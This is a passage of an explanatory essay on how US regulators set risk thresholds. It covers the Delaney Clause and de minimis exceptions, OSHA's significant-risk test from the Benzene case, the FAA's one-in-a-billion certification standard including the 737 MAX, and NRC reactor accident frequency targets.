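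The FDA had a better scientific case for an exception here than in 1986, since it doubted that the rat tumours meant much for people, but it did not claim one. When a commenter asked it to consider alternatives to a ban, it answered that it had no discretion to do so. The law firm Keller and Heckman reports that the FDA also denied a hearing to Micro-Tracers, a company that uses the dye to check whether medicated animal feed has been properly mixed. The company had complained, among other things, that the agency ignored this use.

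Yet the FDA had known about the rat tumours for decades. In 1990 it cited them when it ended the dye's provisional approval for cosmetics such as lipstick, but it left the permanent approval for food in place for another 35 years. It revoked the food approval after the Center for Science in the Public Interest and other groups filed a petition. Officials who may not declare a risk trivial can sometimes get the same result, without having to explain why, by leaving an old approval in place.

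### Should agencies have this latitude?

An open exception at least requires an agency to publish and defend its estimate. It may also prevent a banned substance from being replaced by a worse one. Osteen, in *Pesticide Regulation Issues*, argues that rules like the Delaney Clause stop officials from comparing a pesticide with its alternatives, so a ban can increase other dangers and the cost of growing food. William Reilly, who headed the EPA when it lost *Les*, made a similar prediction. Such substitutions are plausible, but Reilly's warning and the judges' example of the two dyes were hypothetical.

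A rule applied literally can also become stricter without a change in the law, as scientists identify more carcinogens. The cosmetics industry told the court in *Young* that scientists knew of four human carcinogens in 1958 and 37 by 1978, along with more than 500 substances that caused cancer in animals. Suspected carcinogens had come to include vitamins C and D. Williams replied that a separate exemption for familiar ingredients might protect such foods, and that Congress would step in if it did not.

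The maxim was originally meant to save officials' time, but that is a weaker reason to exempt carcinogens. Williams observed that the FDA had to do extra work to show that the dyes were nearly harmless. Its estimates also depended on assumptions, such as the shape of the dose-response curve at low doses, and choosing among them is partly a policy decision. An agency with that much freedom to choose its assumptions could undo a ban that Congress had deliberately made absolute.

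Congress corrected the rule for pesticides four years after *Les*, when farmers and food companies stood to lose a lot. It left the colour clause unchanged, which fits Williams's guess that legislators thought dyes expendable, but may also mean that Congress seldom fixes a rule whose costs are small.

### After the end of deference

Under the *Chevron* doctrine, which dates from 1984, federal judges generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended this practice in June 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means.

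The power to exempt trivial matters is older than *Chevron* and does not require an unclear statute. The EPA considered both justifications when it drafted a Clean Air Act rule to exempt routine maintenance at industrial plants, and its lawyers shifted from the de minimis argument towards *Chevron*. An agency in that position today has more reason to stay with de minimis, because judges will no longer defer to its reading of an unclear statute.

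*Loper Bright* gives the FDA no new way around the Delaney Clause. The judges in *Young* had already refused to defer to the agency because they thought Congress's intention was clear. Cases will be harder when a statute leaves unclear whether Congress would have tolerated an exception. Leventhal's presumption favours the agency in those cases, but he based it on the purpose of regulatory laws and on judges' reluctance to order pointless work. A judge who cares more about the literal wording might be less willing to allow an exception.

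Such a judge would still have to consider two opinions by Antonin Scalia, the Supreme Court's best-known advocate of reading statutes literally. In 1992 he described the maxim about trifles as part of the background against which legislatures write all their laws. In 2014, in a case about the same permit programme as *Alabama Power*, he wrote that the EPA could exempt plants from greenhouse gas controls if they emitted only a de minimis amount, but that it would have to justify the amount it chose. Judges still defer to agencies on questions of fact after *Loper Bright*, so the EPA's evidence that an amount is trivial should carry more weight in court than its opinion that the statute allows an exception.

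## Significant risk and the Benzene case

In *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), the Supreme Court struck down a new limit on workers' exposure to benzene, a liquid in petrol and industrial solvents that evaporates easily and can cause leukaemia. While the FDA and the EPA had wanted permission to overlook trivial risks, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets safety rules for American workplaces, wanted to control a risk without showing that it was large enough to matter. According to the leading opinion, OSHA must find that workers face a *significant risk* before it may tighten a standard for a toxic substance.

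### A limit of one part per million

Since 1971 OSHA had allowed workplace air to contain 10 parts of benzene per million, averaged over an eight-hour day. In February 1978 it cut the limit to 1 part per million. The law told OSHA to choose the standard that best assures, "to the extent feasible", that no employee will suffer material impairment of health, even after a working life of exposure. OSHA's general policy for carcinogens was to presume that no dose was safe unless somebody clearly proved otherwise, and to set the limit as low as the affected industries could manage while remaining viable.

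Under this policy, OSHA did not need evidence that 10 parts per million had harmed anyone. When it proposed the new rule, it asked for comments on whether 1 part per million was the lowest feasible limit, but not on whether 10 was dangerous.

Justice Stevens (1980), in *Court rejects benzene exposure standards as exceeding OSHA's statutory authority*, called the evidence of harm at 10 parts per million "sketchy at best". Nobody disputed that high exposures caused leukaemia. At two Ohio factories, government researchers had found at least five times the expected number of cases, but there were no reliable measurements of how much benzene those workers had breathed. In the only study that suggested a leukaemia risk at low levels, by Dow Chemical, three of 594 workers had died of leukaemia, against an expected 0.2, and none of the three seemed to have breathed more than 9 parts per million.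 Dow's researchers did not take this as proof that benzene was to blame, because the three had probably worked with other carcinogens too and no leukaemia deaths had been found among workers with much higher exposures.

An industry witness extrapolated from existing studies to estimate that current exposures would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. That is a risk of about 1 in 90,000 a year for each worker, or 1 in 2,000 over a 45-year career. OSHA rejected the estimate, partly because it thought the exposure records were too poor to support one. It added that it had to choose the most protective feasible limit in any case.

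OSHA expected the rule to cost $266 million in equipment and about $200 million more in its first year. The rule would reduce benzene exposure for only 35,000 workers. The initial cost for each of these workers was $1,390 in the rubber industry and $82,000 in the refineries that produced benzene.

### Why a safe workplace may still carry some risk

Stevens began with the statute's definition of a workplace standard, which must be "reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide safe or healthful employment". He inferred that OSHA must find a workplace unsafe before it issues a standard. But "safe" does not mean free of risk, he reasoned, since few people would call driving a car or breathing city air unsafe, though both carry some risk. A workplace is therefore unsafe only if it threatens workers with a significant risk of harm. Once OSHA has found such a risk, it can ask how low a limit is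 feasible.

Stevens also worried about how much power OSHA would have without this requirement. Government scientists had listed 2,415 suspected workplace carcinogens, and OSHA's policy could have imposed enormous costs for each, however small the danger. He thought the Constitution might not let Congress hand over so much power. He also noted that OSHA had not followed its own theory consistently. It excused employers from giving medical examinations if their air contained less than 0.5 parts per million of benzene, though under that theory it had to assume that some of their workers were still at risk.

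OSHA had left it to industry to prove that a safe level existed. Stevens put the burden on the agency, which had to show that long-term exposure to 10 parts per million "more likely than not" presented a significant risk. He did not want this requirement to become "a mathematical straitjacket", so OSHA did not have to calculate an exact probability and could use cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them. Deciding which risks were significant would be largely a matter of policy.

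Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant. But if regularly inhaling petrol vapour with 2 per cent benzene has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being fatal, he wrote, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant. OSHA's rule did not cover petrol stations, where more than 795,000 people worked with petrol that could contain that much benzene. The second risk in his examples is a million times the first, and Stevens did not say where between them a risk becomes significant.

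The gap is smaller than it looks, because the water figure is for a single drink and the petrol figure is for a habit. Someone who drinks five glasses of water a day for 70 years has about 128,000 drinks. At one in a billion each, the lifetime risk is about 1 in 8,000, or about an eighth of the risk in the petrol example. Stevens presumably wanted one obviously trivial risk and one obviously serious one. Only two other justices, Warren Burger and Potter Stewart, joined the part of his opinion that contains the examples.

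### Powell, Rehnquist and the dissent

Lewis Powell agreed that OSHA needed to find a significant risk, but he did not think it always had to estimate the risk in numbers. If no known method could produce a reasonable estimate, the agency could rely on the weight of expert opinion. He concluded that OSHA had not done enough for benzene, though he thought the question was close. He would also have required the costs of a standard to be reasonably related to its benefits. Otherwise, he argued, an industry might use up its resources on one hazard and leave its workers exposed to others.

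William Rehnquist supplied the fifth vote against the rule, for a different reason. He thought Congress had avoided the hard question of whether to disregard possible future deaths because preventing them would cost too much. He called the phrase "to the extent feasible" "a legislative mirage" that gave OSHA no guidance. He would have struck down the feasibility requirement wherever OSHA could not identify a safe level or could not feasibly reach one, so that Congress would have to decide.

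Thurgood Marshall wrote for the four dissenters. Congress had told OSHA to protect every employee from material impairment of health as far as feasible. Marshall found nothing in the statute that made this duty depend on a "significant" risk, and he accused Stevens of inventing the condition. He thought the statute already limited OSHA enough, because "material" excluded trivial injuries and "feasible" prevented the agency from ruining an industry.

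He also worried about uncertainty. Leukaemia could take from two to more than 20 years to appear, and employers had kept poor records of exposure. Direct evidence about levels between 1 and 10 parts per million was therefore unlikely for the foreseeable future, and workers would bear the risk in the meantime. If the courts insisted on a number, OSHA would either do nothing or have to present arbitrary assumptions to the public as knowledge.

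Marshall had the better argument about the wording, since neither provision mentions significance. But on his reading, OSHA would apparently have to make a factory spend all its spare profits to halve a one-in-a-billion risk of leukaemia, because the injury would be material and the expense feasible. Even OSHA had avoided going that far when it excused employers whose benzene levels were below 0.5 parts per million.

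### Cotton dust

The next year the Court considered a limit on cotton dust, which causes byssinosis, or "brown lung", a disease that can severely disable textile workers. OSHA had a study showing that 25 per cent of workers would have at least a mild form at 500 micrograms per cubic metre of air, the limit industry proposed for yarn factories, and about 13 per cent at OSHA's limit of 200. In *American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan*, the Court upheld most of the standard by five votes to three. Justice Brennan (1981), in *Court upholds OSHA cotton dust exposure standards that did not consider a cost benefit analysis*, found it "difficult to imagine what else the agency could do" to show a significant risk.

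The textile companies also wanted OSHA to show that the benefits of the limit were worth its costs. Brennan answered that "feasible" means capable of being done, and that Congress had already put workers' health above every other consideration except those that made protecting it unachievable.

Brennan wrote in a footnote that every such standard for a toxic substance must address a significant risk. That gave Stevens's requirement a majority. Within a year of the Benzene decision, all the dissenters had joined an opinion that accepted the requirement, including Marshall, who had been certain that it would "not stand the test of time".

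Under the two rulings, whether OSHA can regulate a risk depends on whether it finds the risk significant, not on whether the benefits justify the cost. Suppose a solvent gives workers a 1 in 200 risk of fatal cancer over a career, and removing it would cost $100 million for each death prevented. If the industry can afford that, OSHA may not choose a weaker limit to save money. A second solvent carries a risk of 1 in a million, which a $10 filter would remove. If OSHA does not consider that risk significant, it cannot require the filter. The British test of what is reasonably practicable would probably give the opposite result in both cases.

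### Benzene again, and the one-in-a-thousand benchmark

OSHA's *Benzene* (1987) brought back the limit of 1 part per million, this time with a risk assessment, and the limit took effect that December. According to *More lessons from early warnings* (2016), an article in the industrial hygiene magazine The Synergist, the agency predicted 10 deaths per 1,000 workers even at the new limit. It went no lower because it did not think a lower limit was feasible. If the risk is proportional to exposure, the old limit would have meant about 100 deaths per 1,000.

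That is 200 times the 1 in 2,000 implied by the industry witness's estimate. The two sides disagreed about the science, but they were also estimating different risks. The witness had estimated a population risk, the number of deaths from workers' actual exposures, which were often far below the limit. Of 496 exposed workers in petrochemical plants, for example, only seven had breathed more than 5 parts per million. The 1987 rule relied on an individual risk, that of someone who spends a whole career at the limit. OSHA has to consider such a worker because the statute refers to an employee with regular exposure throughout his working life.

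Some workers were exposed to levels that high. *Quantitative assessment of lives lost due to delay in the regulation of occupational exposure to benzene* estimates that between 1978 and 1987 about 9,600 Americans worked with benzene at 1 to 10 parts per million and another 370 at higher levels.

OSHA has since routinely treated an extra risk of death of one in a thousand over a 45-year working life as significant. The figure comes from Stevens's petrol example, though he gave no period of years. Spread evenly over 45 years, the risk is about 1 in 45,000 a year, well inside the band that British regulators call tolerable. It is also a thousand times the lifetime cancer risk that the FDA allows from a drug residue in meat. OSHA does not claim that every risk below one in a thousand is insignificant, and the Court has never set a lower boundary, so employers cannot tell from the benchmark how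 small a risk must be to escape regulation. The Synergist warns of "risk creep", in which officials who accept one death may come to accept two, three or a hundred.

Producing these findings takes a lot of work. By the late 1980s OSHA had issued full health standards for only 24 individual chemicals, according to *OSHA Feasibility Regulatory Analyses*. It tried to catch up by setting limits for about 430 in one rule. In 1992 a federal appeals court threw out the whole rule, mainly because OSHA had not shown a significant risk for each chemical separately.

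### The requirement in 2025 and 2026

OSHA still regards the finding as binding. In July 2025 it proposed to change the respirator rules for benzene, and its *90 FR 28321 Benzene* quotes Stevens's test as the law. The agency argued that its 1987 finding supports the standard as a whole, so it needs no new finding for each provision and only has to show that the provision is reasonably related to the standard's purpose. J. J. Keller's *OSHA reopens benzene comment period* (2026) reports that OSHA took further comments until 27 August 2026.

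OSHA is now using the same test to remove rules. According to the law firm Haynes Boone's *OSHA issues wave of rules one final and 25 proposed*, the agency has proposed to drop its lighting standard for construction sites because the standard "does not reduce a significant risk to workers". It reasons that employers can see when a site is too dark and will fix the problem because people need light to work well. The agency doubts that the rule makes much difference, though it does not deny that working in the dark is dangerous. The rule's effect is hard to establish, since some employers may provide good lighting only because the rule exists.

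### Significant risk and de minimis risk compared

An agency with de minimis authority must regulate unless it can prove that the gain would be trivial, whereas OSHA may not tighten a standard until it has shown a significant risk. Burger blurred this difference in his separate opinion in the Benzene case. He cited Judge Leventhal's *Alabama Power* ruling and wrote that OSHA had "authority to refrain" from regulating insignificant risks, but Stevens's opinion requires OSHA to refrain.

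The default hardly matters when a risk is very large or very small, because an agency can easily prove what it needs to, but it matters a great deal when nobody can estimate the risk. Suppose a new solvent damages DNA in a test tube, but nobody has tested it on animals and no worker has used it long enough to develop cancer. Toxicologists cannot say whether a career of exposure would kill one worker in 50 or one in 50 million.

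Two agencies with the same evidence about a solvent could have to act differently. An agency whose statute orders it to control every substance that damages DNA would have to regulate the solvent, because it cannot prove that the gain from regulating would be trivial. OSHA would have to wait, because it cannot show that the solvent more likely than not poses a significant risk.

OSHA's position may be a little better than this suggests. Powell and the four dissenters all accepted that it could sometimes act without a numerical estimate. If experienced toxicologists testified that the solvent was probably about as dangerous as a known carcinogen, OSHA might be able to rely on their judgement. Testimony that they could not rule out cancer would not be enough, and that was roughly OSHA's argument about benzene at 10 parts per million.

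Stevens thought Marshall exaggerated the difficulty, since OSHA had refused to estimate the benefits of its rule partly because it believed that only absolute safety was acceptable. The agency produced an estimate for benzene seven years later, which suggests that Stevens was partly right. But by then it had better data, including an animal experiment. In 1978 scientists had not yet induced leukaemia in laboratory animals with benzene.

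Stevens also suggested that OSHA could learn more about such hazards by requiring employers to monitor the air and examine workers even when exposure is below the permitted limit. OSHA could then tighten the limit if the results were worse than expected. This could work for benzene, because blood tests may reveal damage before a worker becomes seriously ill. It would be much less useful for the solvent if the first sign of harm is a tumour 20 years later.

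## "Extremely improbable" failures in aircraft certification

Aircraft makers must show that certain dangers are negligible before an airliner may carry passengers, whereas OSHA must show that a chemical endangers workers before it may tighten a limit. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American airliners, requires every catastrophic failure of an aircraft's systems to be *extremely improbable*. Engineers read this as a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour or less.

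In places, the "extremely improbable" standard works as a de minimis rule. Under the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), which revised the safety rules for large aircraft, an airliner must be able to keep flying and land safely after any combination of flight-control failures "not shown to be extremely improbable". A designer who shows that two failures will almost never coincide therefore does not have to design for that combination. Most of the difficulty is in estimating the probability.

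### Severity and allowed probability

The FAA's accompanying guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), describes an accepted method for manufacturers. They first list the aircraft's "failure conditions", which are harmful states such as the loss of all pitch control, regardless of which broken parts cause them. They then judge how severe each condition would be, which determines how often it is allowed to happen.

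| Class | Effect | Allowed probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience, such as a dead entertainment screen | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort for passengers | About 1 in 1,000 or less |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins or much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 or less |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or death or serious injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million or less |
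| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion or less |

The last two limits are roughly consistent with a limit on expected deaths. If a hazardous failure killed one person and a catastrophic one killed 100, each limit would allow one death per 10 million flight hours. The match is only approximate because the catastrophic limit is the same for an aircraft with 20 seats as for one with 500.

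The FAA also defines the classes in words. An extremely improbable failure is one that nobody expects to happen in the combined working lives of all aircraft of that type. Suppose 1,000 airliners of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, or 90 million hours in all. A failure with a probability of one in a billion per hour would have about a 9 per cent chance of ever happening. At one in 10 million per hour, it would happen about nine times.

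These limits are approximate. Component failure rates are seldom known precisely, so the FAA may accept a calculated figure of three in a billion as "on the order of" one in a billion.

### Where one in a billion came from

British officials worked out the number from the 1960s on, starting with the certification of Concorde. According to the FAA, they put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that a tenth of these came from the design of the aircraft's systems. Systems on the new aircraft should therefore cause no more than one severe accident per 10 million flight hours.

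That limit covered all catastrophic system failures together. To check it, engineers would have had to analyse every hazard and add up the results, which the officials found burdensome and somewhat impractical. The officials instead assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided the limit of one in 10 million equally among them, which gave each a limit of one in a billion.

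The FAA adopted the British approach in 1982, when designers were relying more and more on electronics to keep aircraft flying. The agency mainly wanted to prevent the spread of these systems from making catastrophic accidents more likely. The figure of one in a billion is therefore a share of the risk passengers already faced, rather than an estimate of what risk is too small to matter.

The reasoning is easier to follow than Mantel and Bryan's choice of one in 100 million, but it depends on a rough estimate and a convenient assumption. If an aircraft had 500 catastrophic failure conditions, all at the limit, its systems would cause one accident per two million hours, half the total accident rate of the 1960s. Even with 100 conditions at the limit, the 1,000 airliners in the example would have an average of nine such accidents over their working lives, although any particular one of the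 100 failures would be unlikely to happen.

The FAA has kept the number because aircraft designed this way have had an acceptable safety record, but it says the figures are not targets for the accident rate. The figures were based on aviation's accident record and a guess about its aircraft, so anyone who wants to apply the criterion to another technology, as some have proposed for AI, would need to redo the division with that technology's own figures.

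### No single failure may be catastrophic

The FAA requires a manufacturer to assume that any single component will fail during a flight, however unlikely that is, and to design the aircraft so that the failure is not catastrophic. A manufacturer therefore cannot comply by relying on one extraordinarily reliable part. The British had the same rule for Concorde, and because of it they at first set no numerical limit for an individual catastrophic failure.

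If an aircraft would crash without its hydraulic pump, a pump that fails once in 100,000 flight hours fails 10,000 times too often to meet the limit of one failure in a billion hours. Two such pumps that fail independently would both fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours, which is well within the limit. Engineers can measure a failure rate of one in 100,000 hours in a workshop, but they could hardly measure a rate of one in a billion for a single pump.

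For most aircraft systems, the ban on catastrophic single failures long rested on guidance and practice. The FAA (1988) told manufacturers that no single failure should prevent a safe landing, and that they should assume further failures on the same flight unless the combination was extremely improbable. In 2024 the FAA wrote the ban explicitly into its main rule on aircraft systems.

While the FAA was drafting a related rule, on failures that put extra load on an aircraft's structure, Airbus, Bombardier and the Canadian regulator asked it to exclude single failures that a manufacturer had shown to be extremely improbable. Boeing thought the rule should cover single failures regardless of their probability. The FAA kept them in because it had concluded that excluding them would reduce safety.

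There is a narrow exception for failures so implausible that any knowledgeable, experienced person would say they would not happen. The FAA does not let manufacturers use probability calculations to make that case. A few real dangers, such as an engine that bursts and throws out fragments, come under separate rules. Jammed flight controls do too, because the FAA considers it impractical to calculate their probability. The designer has to assume that the jam has happened and show that the aircraft can still land.

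### How a good number can mislead

The calculation for the two pumps is right only if they fail independently. Suppose that one pump failure in 1,000 has a cause that also disables the other pump, such as a fire between them or a mechanic who makes the same mistake on both. The aircraft would then lose both pumps about once in 100 million hours, which is ten times the limit and 100 times the calculated rate. The FAA therefore treats multiple failures as one unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. Engineers check the aircraft zone by zone for places where a leak or a burst tyre could damage several systems at once.

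A backup may also have failed already without anyone noticing. If a backup valve fails once in a million hours and mechanics test it every 1,000 hours, there is a one in 1,000 chance that it has failed by the end of that interval. If the main valve also fails once in a million hours, the chance of losing both is at most about one in a billion per hour. But that figure is an average over flights with working and failed backups. On a flight that leaves with a failed backup, passengers face a risk of one in a million per hour, a thousand times the limit.

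The 2024 rule limits such risks separately. If a hidden failure could combine with one other failure to destroy the aircraft, the manufacturer must first show that adding more protection is impractical. The combined probability of the hidden failures must be no more than one in 1,000, and after any one of them has happened, the remaining chance of catastrophe must be no more than about one in 100,000 per hour. An aircraft that only just met both limits would still exceed the one-in-a-billion limit, so the manufacturer has to do better on at least one.

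For these reasons, the FAA does not accept a calculation on its own. Meeting the one-in-a-billion figure is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen, and manufacturers must justify their data and assumptions as well as their arithmetic.

### Why testing cannot confirm the figure

Suppose a flight computer fails at a constant but unknown rate of λ times an hour. The probability that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT), which is about 5 per cent when λT is 3. So if engineers test the computer for T hours and see no failures, they can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is no higher than about 3/T.

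Showing with 95% confidence that a computer's failure rate is at most one in a billion per hour takes about three billion hours of testing without a failure. One computer would need about 342,000 years to accumulate those hours, and a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year each would need 1,000 years. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. A more realistic test, with ten computers running for a year without a failure, would show only that the rate is at most about one in 29,000 per hour.

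The same fleet could fly 30 million hours in ten years. If no system failure destroyed an aircraft in that time, this would support the limit of one in 10 million for all such failures together. Experience can therefore test the total from which the British started, but only after passengers have flown for a decade, and it can't confirm the share allotted to each failure.

With pumps and valves, engineers can avoid this problem by testing parts separately and multiplying their failure probabilities. Software is harder because it fails when it encounters a situation that its programmers handled wrongly, not because it wears out, and every copy contains the same mistake. In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, argued that no statistical method could establish that software met the one-in-a-billion standard. They concluded that even models that extrapolate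 from the rate at which programmers find and fix faults would need impossible amounts of testing.

Butler and Finelli also examined having several teams write the same program separately and letting the computers vote. If three versions each failed once in 100,000 hours, independently, two would fail in the same hour only about three times in 10 billion hours. But in an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, published in 1986, 27 separately written versions of a program failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. Programmers evidently tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases. Butler and Finelli pointed out that demonstrating independence at such low failure rates would require the same testing it was supposed to replace.

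Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year by asking what a reasonable person should believe after a successful test. If an observer starts with no strong opinion and sees a program run for T hours without failing, the chance they should give it of running another t hours without failing is about T/(T + t). After 100,000 faultless hours, the program has only an even chance of lasting another 100,000. To be confident of a billion hours, an observer would need to have been almost certain that the program was reliable before the test began. Littlewood and Strigini looked for other grounds for such certainty, including good working methods, experience with earlier programs and mathematical proof, and found none strong enough.

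They claimed only that nobody could show that a given program was this reliable, not that such software was impossible. This is compatible with the FAA's approach, which accepts that exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible and lets manufacturers rely on "development assurance", a disciplined process of specifying, reviewing and checking the design. The worse the consequences of a failure, the more rigorous the process has to be. This gives good reason to expect fewer mistakes, but it does not produce a failure rate to use in the calculation.

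### The Boeing 737 MAX

The calculation also depends on what pilots do when something breaks. The FAA does not consider it feasible to estimate the probability of crew errors. If pilots can recognise a failure and the necessary response does not overload them, analysts may assume they will carry it out successfully, which in effect sets the probability of their failing at zero.

Boeing relied on such an assumption for the 737 MAX, which the FAA certified in 2017. The aircraft's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was software that could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. It used readings from a single sensor, which measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Boeing classed mistaken activation of MCAS in normal flight as a major failure. It expected pilots to notice the movement, pull back on the controls and, if necessary,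 use an existing procedure to switch off the stabiliser's motor.

That classification mattered more than any failure rate. The limit for a major failure is one in 100,000 per flight hour, and the ban on single failures applies only to catastrophic ones. If Boeing had judged that the failure could destroy the aircraft, it could not have let MCAS depend on one sensor, however reliable that sensor was.

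In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading repeatedly triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the aircraft crashed into the sea. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in March 2019 after another false reading. The two accidents killed 346 people. In September 2019 the US National Transportation Safety Board reported that Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a simulator by making the stabiliser move, but had not simulated the sensor failure that would cause the movement. In the real accidents the bad reading also set off a stall warning and alerts about speed and altitude, so the crews had to deal with several apparent problems at once.

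The day before the Lion Air crash, other pilots had the same fault on the same aircraft, switched off the stabiliser's motor and landed safely. The Ethiopian pilots also switched off the motor, but at high speed they could not turn the stabiliser back by hand. A realistic analysis would have needed a probability of recovery above zero but below one.

Even a small chance that a crew would fail to recover would have made a large difference. Suppose, for illustration, that the sensor gave a dangerous false reading once in a million flight hours. If one crew in ten failed to recover, there would be a crash every 10 million hours, which is 100 times the rate allowed for a catastrophic failure. To stay within the limit, at least 999 crews in 1,000 would have to recover, and the FAA does not think anyone can measure crew performance well enough to show that.

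Boeing's redesigned software compares two sensors and does not push the nose down repeatedly in response to one event. Congress also told the FAA to make manufacturers document failure modes and pilots' response times more clearly, and the FAA did so in the 2024 guidance. Manufacturers now have to consider what happens if the crew does not respond as expected in the time available, and whether to change the crew's task or the system. Once specialists judge a response reasonable, though, manufacturers may still count it as certain in their analysis.

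## Accident frequency targets for nuclear reactors

Nuclear regulators set one target for all of a plant's possible accidents combined, whereas the FAA sets a separate limit for each catastrophic failure of an aircraft. The usual measure is *core damage frequency*, the estimated number of accidents per reactor-year that seriously damage the nuclear fuel. The American target is at most one such accident per 10,000 reactor-years.

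### Event trees and fault trees

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American civilian reactors, had no method for calculating accident frequencies until it published a study of accident risks in 1975. Before then, according to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), officials imagined certain severe accidents, made pessimistic assumptions about them and judged whether the plant would still protect the public. In the newer method, called *probabilistic risk assessment*, analysts draw an event tree, which starts with a disturbance and branches each time a safety system could work or fail. For each system they also draw a fault tree, which shows the broken parts and human errors that could make the system fail.

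Suppose a plant loses its connection to the electricity grid once every 20 years and then needs one of two diesel generators to run its cooling pumps. Each generator fails to start one time in 50, so both fail independently 4 times in 10,000. In the fault tree, causes that disable both at once, such as contaminated fuel, add another 6 in 10,000, for a total of one in 1,000. If the operators then have a one in 10 chance of failing to restore power before the reactor overheats, this sequence damages the core once in 200,000 reactor-years (1/20 × 1/1,000 × 1/10). If the containment, the strong building around the reactor, has a one in 10 chance of failing soon afterwards, the sequence causes a large early release of radioactive material once in two million reactor-years. Analysts add up the frequencies of thousands of such sequences to get the plant's core damage frequency.

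The results can change greatly when analysts revise their assumptions. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), a watchdog group, pointed to Sequoyah and Watts Bar, two Tennessee plants with the same reactor design and owner. Analysts first calculated that an accident was about 13 times as likely at Watts Bar, then reduced this to twice as likely. The group also complained that a backup shutdown system in General Electric's reactors had been much less reliable in practice than predicted.

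The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards conceded in 1987 that nobody could calculate risk precisely. It still thought that officials would make more consistent decisions with risk estimates than without them. Rodricks defended cancer risk assessment on similar grounds.

### The 1986 safety goals

After part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, a presidential commission told the NRC to explain more clearly how safe it wanted reactors to be. The NRC responded in 1986 with a policy that a plant's neighbours should bear "no significant additional risk to life and health", and set two numerical objectives. For an average person within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the risk of dying in all other accidents. For the population within 10 miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the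 plant should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the cancer risk from all other causes.

In the 1980s about one American in 2,000 died in an accident each year, and about one in 500 died of cancer. The objectives allowed a thousandth of each risk, or about one in 2 million a year for prompt death and one in 500,000 for cancer. The yearly risk that British regulators call broadly acceptable, one in a million, falls between the two.

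The NRC thought the 0.1 per cent ratio was low enough that people living nearby "would have no special concern", but it did not claim that a risk above that level would be significant. Many industry commenters had preferred 1 per cent. NRC staff later noted that the policy was not a regulation. The agency uses it to judge whether its rules as a whole are strict enough, not to decide whether to license a particular plant.

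Both objectives count only deaths. An accident that drove 100,000 people from their homes for decades but killed nobody would not count against either. NRC staff raised the problem in 1997 and 2000, with Chernobyl in mind, but advised against a numerical goal for contaminated land because they thought the methods for predicting contamination were too weak. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the NRC considered the question again and decided only to update its cost-benefit guidance.

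The NRC had also excluded sabotage when it tried out the goals in 1983, because it saw no basis for measuring the risk. It still intended to do everything necessary to keep that risk very low by other means, so the exclusion was not a de minimis judgement.

### From deaths to accident frequencies

To check a reactor against the health objectives, analysts must predict how radioactive material will spread and whom it will harm. The advisory committee wanted simpler targets that depended mainly on the plant. In 1980 it proposed a goal of one in 10,000 per reactor-year for large-scale melting of the fuel. It doubted that anyone could show with great confidence that the frequency was much lower, because sabotage, earthquakes and multiple failures were so hard to analyse, so the number partly reflects what engineers could hope to demonstrate. In 1973, government staff had suggested one in a million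 for serious accidents, though they defined such accidents by the radiation dose outside the plant.

The NRC included the one-in-10,000 figure in its 1983 trial policy, left it out of the final version in 1986, and in 1990 called it "a very useful subsidiary benchmark".

The NRC had more trouble setting a target for releases. In 1986 it suggested that a large release should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, without defining "large". Its staff spent years looking for a definition and concluded in 1993 that any they chose would make the guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives. They abandoned the search, and in 1997 they proposed a limit of one in 100,000 reactor-years for a large *early* release, one that happens before people nearby can evacuate. They derived this limit from the objective for prompt deaths. At that frequency, a neighbour's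 yearly risk of prompt death is no more than one in 2 million if each such release gives the average person within a mile at most a one in 20 chance of such a death.

The NRC uses both targets when a plant's owner asks to change the technical basis of its licence. If the plant exceeds either target, the agency expects the change not to increase that frequency. In 2001 the commissioners declined to add the targets to the official policy, which has not changed since 1986.

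The NRC comes closest to a de minimis rule when it considers ordering improvements at existing plants. Unless an improvement is necessary for adequate protection or to comply with existing rules, it must bring a "substantial increase" in safety that justifies its cost. Suppose a $10,000 valve would prevent one $10 billion core-damage accident in 10 million reactor-years. Over 40 years the valve would save an expected $40,000, but the NRC probably still could not require it because the increase in safety is too small.

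Other countries have chosen similar or stricter figures:

| Country | Core damage, per reactor-year | Large release, per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000, for an early release |
| Japan | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Canada, new plants | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Finland, new plants | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 million |

Japan, Canada and Finland define a large release as more than 100 terabecquerels of caesium-137, roughly a hundredth of what escaped at Fukushima. Caesium can make land uninhabitable for decades, so their targets cover some of the harm that the American goals omit. American manufacturers also aimed for one in 100,000 when they designed new reactors in the 1980s and 1990s. The NRC praised them for this goal but refused to make it a requirement.

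### Hazards that analysts may leave out

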